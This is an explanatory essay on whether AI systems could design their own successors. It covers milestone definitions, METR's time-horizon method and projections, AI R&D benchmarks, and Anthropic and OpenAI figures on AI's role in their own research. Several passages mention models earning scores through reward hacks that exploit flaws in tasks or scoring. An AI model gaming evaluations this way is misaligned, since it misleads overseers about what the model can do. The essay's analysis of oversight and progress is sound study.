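# When AI systems might design their own successors, and why institutions may expect it too late

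## What it would mean for an AI system to design its successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They write that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They describe a trend towards an AI system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. This would require the trend to go far enough and enough compute (the computing power that companies use to train models, run experiments and operate the finished systems). Favaro and Clark add that no such system exists yet and that one is not inevitable.

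The claim is about a possibility and gives no date. It compares when such a system might arrive with how ready governments, regulators, companies and others would be to deal with it, so it could turn out true because AI research moved fast or because institutions moved slowly. Evidence of fast research doesn't show that institutions are unready, which needs separate evidence. Anthropic also did not claim that the rest of the world would change at once. Doctors would still need decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and elections would still be held when the constitution provides for them. The essay also allows for a future in which progress stalls, though Favaro and Clark think it unlikely. Anthropic sells the technology in question. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* conceded that a market leader's call for the option of a pause invites cynicism,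 but judged that the company's leaders seemed sincere.

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Today's claim requires a system to be good at only one occupation, AI R&D, which is the research and engineering by which companies make and improve AI models. Such a system could still be worse than people at many other things, so it could arrive well before Good's machine. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his machine. It is less certain to follow from a system that is competent at AI R&D, which might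 run short of compute or find that each new improvement takes more work than the last.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that its next frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, would reason better with more worked mathematics in its training data. Someone first has to decide that this idea deserves time and compute ahead of colleagues' other ideas. The team then trains several small models that differ only in the share of mathematics in their data, and compares their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. Testing a bad idea this way wastes little time or compute. But a change that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, so the team also has to judge which results to trust.

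If the idea survives, other people collect the data. They look for new sources of mathematical text, filter out junk, or have existing models write new exercises. In the main training run, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. This happens on a large cluster of chips, while engineers watch for failing hardware and signs of unstable training. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, researchers show it examples of good answers and let it attempt tasks, strengthening whatever behaviour led to success (reinforcement learning). Finally, they test the model for ability and danger, and use the results to develop new ideas.

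*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to list everything the work consists of. It sorts more than sixty tasks by activity rather than by training stage, partly because the same jobs, such as writing code for experiments, turn up at every stage. The activities are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A system that designed its successor alone would have to manage nearly all of these tasks, including the dull ones, because a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop. It might skip a few tasks that exist only because the researchers are human, such as Epoch AI's example of writing a memo that summarises key takeaways.

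Anthropic divides the work into two broader categories, engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. In the mathematics example, the hunch and the decision to believe the small-scale results are research, and most of the labour in between is engineering. Research judgment, which people in the field often call "research taste", is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and to know which results to trust. Most of the disagreement about how close AI is to designing its successor is about this ability.

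### Milestones on the way to a successor

Several milestones lie between a useful AI assistant and a system that needs no people, and those who seem to disagree about dates are often talking about different milestones. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition alone can double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take.

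John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that companies have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5 distinguishes degrees of such help. At level 2, the AI speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work. At level 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and at level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Someone at the company still makes the decisions at every level up to and including 4. At level 5, the AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement.

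The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, defines a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of a company's coding. To qualify, the system must let the company go as fast without human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. The company may use at most 5% of its compute to run the system, since a coder that used all the compute would leave none for experiments. In 2026 the AI Futures Project described the same milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People still choose what to build and which experiments to run. Some human coders might also keep their jobs, because the test compares AI alone with people alone, and the two together could do better than either.

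*Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out clearly specified research under a person's direction, even when the work would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had such a system. The research intern is hard to rank against the Automated Coder. Its work extends beyond coding to research, but it is easier to achieve in one respect, because OpenAI does not claim that it could replace any group of staff. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

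OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a legitimate AI researcher" in a livestream. This system would also work under human supervision. OpenAI does not say how much of the decision-making it would take over, and the company's post includes no test that outsiders could use to tell whether it had succeeded.

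The AI Futures Project defines its Superhuman AI Researcher more precisely. Such a system must qualify as an Automated Coder, and its research judgment must match that of a company whose human researchers were all as good as its best one. Despite the name, the required level is that of the top human. The system gets 1% of the company's compute for the judgment part. Human researchers become unnecessary at this point because the AI can propose, select, run and interpret the experiments. People could still decide what the company is for and whether to release the result. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this milestone from an AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and from superintelligence, which is roughly where Good's machine would belong.

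In *Automating AI Research*, an essay in his newsletter, Clark uses the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D" for a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He has in mind a frontier model that trains the next frontier model, with people supplying the computers and the money but making none of the research decisions. This requires at least as much independence as the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it may well require less research judgment. Clark thinks that even a fairly uncreative system could improve itself, only more slowly, because so much of AI progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Such a system would meet his definition while falling short of the best human researchers, so someone could consistently expect Clark's milestone before the AI Futures Project's.

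Cotra's own test for full automation avoids the question of judgment. AI R&D counts as fully automated if dismissing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. The test for the Automated Coder compares AI alone with people alone, whereas Cotra's compares AI alone with AI and people together, so it measures what people still add. By any of these standards, the milestone had not been reached in November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

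In full recursive self-improvement, version one of an AI system builds version two, version two builds version three, and so on, without a human researcher having to step in. One successor does not guarantee another, because the second model might be better at chemistry but no better at AI research, or the gains might shrink with each generation until only more compute could restart them. Gains shrink this way in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says no single moment marks the beginning of the process, though he thinks it is useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

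Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Fortune reports that some apply it to any contribution by AI to the improvement of models, and others only to fully autonomous work. OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in its current systems, according to a statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, while Anthropic wrote that the world was not there yet. Because definitions vary, the two companies need not disagree about the facts. Researchers in China have proposed five levels of self-improving AI, with people leading the work at the lower ones. Their preprint, which Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes, has not yet been peer reviewed. From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means the series, and "full" means that no human researcher is needed.

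### Two cases that strain the definitions

Clark expects an AI model to train a small model from start to finish without help before one does the same at the frontier. This would be a real achievement, since the AI would have completed every step from choosing the data to running the final tests. It would also count as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition of the term, and a company could truthfully call it that in a press release.

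But the small model would be weaker than its maker and would replace nothing, so it would not be a successor. The exercise also leaves out much of what makes frontier work hard. Recipes for small models are public, while the builder of the next frontier model has nobody further ahead to copy. A failed frontier run can waste a large part of a company's compute, whereas a failed small run wastes little. Findings from small models also do not always hold for larger ones. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed all the experiments on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents did far better than two human researchers, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Clark's definition is about frontier models, so it rightly excludes an AI system that builds a small one.

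The harder case is a laboratory where AI does 95% of the work and people choose every project. Anthropic's essay describes a similar scenario, in which AI development is largely automated but people still set directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points there. If the 95% is a share of working time, and AI cut the time for that share to nothing, the laboratory could move at most twenty times as fast as before, because the people's 5% would take as long as ever. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Institutions would have good reason to prepare for such a large change, but it still would not be full recursive self-improvement, because the process would stop whenever people stopped doing their part.

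People at an AI laboratory might choose its projects because they choose better than the AI does, or because company policy or the law requires it, even though the AI would choose just as well. In the second case, the laboratory already has a Superhuman AI Researcher and has reached Clark's milestone, since both definitions depend on what a system could do, regardless of what its owners allow. Cotra's test could distinguish the two cases in principle, because dismissing the staff would make progress collapse in the first and barely slow in the second. No company is going to run that experiment. From outside, and perhaps from inside as well, the two cases would look the same, with the same share of work going to AI and the same people signing off on projects.

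## What public tests show, and how they are projected forward

Outsiders cannot see who chooses the projects inside an AI company, but they can test the models it releases. The best-known test comes from METR, the nonprofit where Cotra works. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin quotes that remark in *Against the METR graph* and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether such AI is coming.

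If a model has a ten-hour time horizon, the ten hours are the time a person would need for the tasks, not necessarily the time the model works on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its results.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. Each has full instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longest tasks in the original collection. It requires code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies as they arrive, without counting any payment twice. Human experts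 took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR gets these times by hiring people with about five years of relevant experience. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for quality.

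Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Staff adjust this setup on a few practice tasks. The model then gets six attempts at each real task, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Staff and automated searches look for reward hacks, which are attempts that earn the score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Several people review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change their scores.

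The last step is to fit a curve. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours. It also has about a 20% chance at a fifty-hour task, because on this curve, making a task five times longer than the 50% horizon lowers the chance of success by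 as much as making it five times shorter raises it.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model had a horizon of a little over two hours on the older tasks. It succeeded every time on about a third of these 90-minute to three-hour tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore often doesn't help, because some tasks of a given length are beyond its ability.

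### The values so far, and how fast they double

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
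| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January revision and are approximate, because METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives the value for Opus 4.6. The value for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. After testing Mythos Preview, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

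METR therefore needed harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new collection, with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Hamza Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He adds that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

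Most of the other doubling times in circulation describe the same series over different periods. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the January revision, the doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. The 89-day figure is the least reliable of these, since it rests on the fewest models and METR printed no confidence interval for it.

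The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. On the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. METR considers the new collection better but admits that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

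### From twelve hours to a working year

A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long as the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026, or 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the projected wait from February 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
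|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Seven months | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |

Two forecasters who assume doubling times of four and seven months would differ by only a year on when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, but by nearly two years on tasks that take a working year. They could both accept every measurement METR has made and disagree only about whether the fast growth since 2024 will last.

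The starting point is also uncertain, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.6 that runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in July 2026 starting from 66 hours, or in October 2027 starting from 5 hours. The date also depends on the required success rate. If 80% horizons stay about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, they reach any given length 2.3 doublings later. A model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would then arrive in early 2028 at the fast rate and around September 2029 at the slow one.

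GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. A four-month doubling predicts a horizon of 40 hours by then, and a seven-month doubling predicts 24. The November result, "about a working week", is close to 40. The match may be partly luck, since METR used different tasks and mostly estimated how long people would take on them, but it counts against the slower rate for 2026. A projection that returns to seven-month doubling should still start from the newer value, which makes the projected dates earlier: about November 2027 for a working month and the end of 2029 for a working year.

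There is a decent argument for such a return. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, attributes the recent pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. A company can expand this training very quickly while it takes up little of the compute budget, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The essay puts the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month figure is right, the slowdown had not shown up by November 2026.

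Forecasters have also been too cautious. Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by February she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on Planned Obsolescence, that those about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Clark reports that she later thought a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. To reach that from a working week in September, the horizon would have to double about every three months.

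All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared several curves in 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. It has also seen no sign of the growth levelling off. That is a reasonable basis for projecting a doubling or two ahead, but a working year is 5.6 doublings beyond a working week. METR has hardly any human times to compare with in that range, and most real projects of that length involve several people, which none of METR's original tasks did.

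### Tests closer to AI research

A system that designs its successor must be good at improving AI models, but few of METR's tasks consist of that work. Clark collects results from narrower tests that come closer to it in the essay where he defines no-human-involved AI R&D. His scores run to spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may well do better.

CORE-Bench gives an AI system the code behind a published research paper and asks it to reproduce the paper's results. The system has to install the right software, run the code and search the output for answers to a set of questions. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. Reproducing results is part of research, but it is junior work, because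 someone else has already had the idea and written the code.

OpenAI's MLE-bench requires more initiative. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. The AI has to build a complete machine-learning system for each competition, and its score is the share of competitions in which its entry would have won a medal. The best score was 16.9% in October 2024 and 64.4% in February 2026. The later system used a Gemini 3 model that could also search for information, so some of the gain may come from the software around the model. Kaggle competitions also set a fixed goal and score each entry against it, while researchers at a company often have to decide what to measure.

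Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor instead of specialised AI chips, and asks them to make it as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November, Opus 4.6 reached 30 times in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The task shows that models can now easily do a kind of work that used to take an engineer a working day. It doesn't show that AI research now goes 52 times faster, because the program starts out unoptimised and leaves a lot to gain, while good engineers have already spent years improving Anthropic's real training code.

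People still outperform AI agents on PostTrainBench, a test of post-training. Each agent receives a small open model and must train it to score as high as possible on one benchmark, for example in mathematics, coding or medical questions. The result is compared with the score of the finished version that the model's developers released. In April 2026 the best agents, built on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged between 25% and 28%, against 51% for the developers' versions.

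This comparison favours the AI in one way, because the developers had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent only has to raise one score. Getting halfway to the human result is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But professional teams at frontier companies made the human versions, which are much harder to match than the work of a contractor doing a task for the first time. Of the four tests, PostTrainBench is the most like a step in making a successor, and it also has the most room left for improvement.

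Clark concludes from results like these that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of AI research it can automate. The benchmarks support the claim about engineering only if high scores predict good performance on real work.

### Whether the scores carry over

One problem is that there are few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate the model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest ones. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee therefore leaves open whether the acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical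 artefact. The new tasks from November make an artefact less likely, but most of their human times are estimates, which adds uncertainty.

With so few long tasks, the way METR treats individual attempts can shift the horizon by hours. If a model passes a 20-hour task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code, METR can count the attempt as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success, or drop it. Scoring can also penalize legitimate attempts. Metavert describes cases that researchers documented in January 2026, in which agents lost points for aiming at a score threshold that their instructions had told them to aim at.

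*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the older collection of tasks and suggests that the gains may come from training on similar work. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then determined the best models' time horizons, and most of them are cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. OpenAI has openly said that it trains its coding models for such skills. Even if no company cheats, horizons will grow faster than other abilities if companies train hardest on the kinds of work that METR tests. This objection is weaker when the question is whether AI systems could design their own successors, because machine-learning engineering is a large part of AI R&D, and the worried forecasters expect AI companies to train their models to do it.

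Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed another 53, together 40% of a collection that its makers had checked with unusual care. The reasons were generally that the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, gives models real problem reports from the software site GitHub and runs automated tests on their fixes. The best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview. Clark treats that score as the practical ceiling, since the remaining failures may reflect errors in the benchmark.

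AI-written fixes can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarises research in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose problems people had screened. METR adds that more feedback or better prompting might have rescued some of the fixes, just as comments on a first attempt would help a human newcomer. So the rejection rate doesn't show that models are incapable of this work, but it does show that a model scoring 90% produces far fewer than nine usable fixes in ten.

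The more general reason for doubt is that automatic scoring favours tidy tasks. METR's original paper, which Witkin quotes at length, lists several differences between its tasks and real work. A computer must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anybody and rarely has to economise on a scarce resource. Few tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake. Choosing the next experiment at an AI company differs on all these points, since colleagues compete for scarce compute and a failed run can be expensive. In METR's paper, models did much worse on the "messier" tasks.

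The payment task from the original collection shows how thoroughly a long task can be specified. Its 3,000 words of instructions cover many of the awkward cases in advance. In a company, somebody would first have to find out what those cases are, probably by asking several people who disagree, and this could easily take longer than some of the coding. A model that completes the task has done a day's work or more, but other people had already put considerable effort into defining that work.

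METR's human times come from contractors who have never seen the project before, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, a horizon of one working month would correspond to about 17 hours, or roughly two working days, for someone who already knew the project.

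The effect on projected dates depends on whether the gap stays the same. A constant tenfold gap is worth 3.3 doublings, so it would delay each date by about 13 months if the doubling time is four months, or about two years if it is seven. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he argues, from OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research tasks, that the gap is widening. If he is right, the slower growth on real work is the trend to project, and the dates projected from METR's chart are too early by an amount that grows each year.

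In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues address the problem of tidy tasks by including tasks that call for judgment and bear on automating AI R&D. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

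Models have improved at the design task. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a curve to the improvement, as METR does for software. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. His reaction fits what is known about training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Companies therefore find it easiest to improve their models on the tasks that are easiest to turn into a benchmark.

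*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office and that none met the standard it sets for its employees. The two models named in the title nevertheless lead Epoch AI's own index of general capability. Epoch AI does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of the AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though METR's chart places the company's best model at tasks that take a person a working week.

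## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

A benchmark can show that a model is able to fix a bug or make a training program run faster, but not whether the company that owns the model finishes its next one sooner. That depends on how often researchers hand work to the AI, how long they spend checking the results, and how much of their week they spend waiting for chips or doing work the AI can't do. Anthropic gave this limitation as its reason for publishing internal data in June 2026, and OpenAI published its own in September.

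Outsiders can rarely check such figures, because the companies hold the records and choose what to release. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figures below come from Anthropic's June essay, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and OpenAI's report of the same month.

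| Company and date | Measure | Result | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude's share of the lines of code merged into production | over 80% | Attribution software |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | A line count |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median) | 130 research staff, about themselves |
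| Anthropic, May 2026 | Success on the most open-ended tasks in coding sessions | 76% | Claude |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agents' running time per working day of human labour | 3.1 working days | Usage records |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | Successful 4–8-hour tasks in which a person stepped in | over half | An AI classifier |

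### More code

Merged code has been added to the company's shared codebase. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged lines before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The 80% figure is conservative, because the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some. Anthropic's leaders have spoken of 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

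The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much of the work it does. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader quoted on Redwood's blog objected that developers at good organisations answer for the quality of the code they merge. The reader argued that this quality would have to have dropped a long way for Greenblatt to be right, but well-written code can also have little value.

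Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so Claude did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

The number of lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It was 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis of Anthropic's figures by METR researcher Kwa (2026). It reached eight times in the next quarter. Anthropic says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to distrust the count. It also says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

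Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. People would still have had to find the rest. If a team writes code eight times as fast but reviewers can't keep up, more changes will be left waiting for review.

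### What the staff think they gain

A productivity gain is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it, while a speed-up is how much faster a company's models improve than they used to. In March, Anthropic polled its staff about productivity and told them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work like the 800 fixes.

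Anthropic thinks the true productivity gain was somewhat below the median answer of four times, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the possible biases. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt finds it unclear what the answer means. Read literally, it implies that Anthropic would do just as well without its AI if every technical employee could work four hours in each hour. He would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed that.

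In November OpenAI published answers to a question that is easier to interpret. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person produces about 1.7 times as much. The gain would be lower if the last few members of a team add less than the first few. Someone who believed in a fourfold gain should have been willing to give up 75% of the team. The companies asked different people at different times, but OpenAI's answers imply a smaller gain even though it asked later, when the models were better.

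Self-estimates have been badly wrong before. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time.

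Kwa puts the result down partly to inexperience with AI. METR's Joel Becker is less sure that the developers were using it badly. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, he says he watched many screen recordings and saw generally reasonable prompting, sometimes better than his own. The trial shows that professional developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. But it tested tools that are now well over a year old, so it doesn't establish whether AI slows developers down in late 2026.

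METR could not repeat the experiment because by 2026 developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI now helps, though developers in 2025 would presumably also have said that it helped. METR (2026) instead surveyed people, who estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

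METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Respondents recalled a gain for March 2025, roughly the period in which METR had measured a slowdown. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because it asked different people about value rather than speed, but people apparently remain optimistic even in hindsight.

### From eight times the code to a productivity gain

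Kwa tries to avoid opinions altogether by working from the line count. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, and assumes that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest version of his model, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function,

productivity gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

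If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an overall gain of about 2.8 times (8^0.5). The gain is less than eightfold because the other half of the job has not changed.

The answer depends little on whether extra code is useful without more of the other work, because the line count already reflects how researchers have rearranged their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would move hours from coding to thinking, and they could merge eight times as much code only if AI made an hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code can replace most other work, researchers would code nearly all day, and AI would have to make each hour only about four times as productive. Kwa gets a gain of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

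The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa assumes it is half, roughly the median of what people told him, but he admits to substantial uncertainty. The same formula gives a gain of exactly 2 if the share is a third and 1.7 if it is a quarter.

A line of code may also be worth less than it was in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a shaky central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, as seems likely, the gain falls to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check.

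Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A gain of about two times is easier to defend, because the estimate depends heavily on the time share and the padding. Counting AI's help with the rest of the job would raise the estimate. If AI made that other half of the work just 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's original 2.8 would become 3.2.

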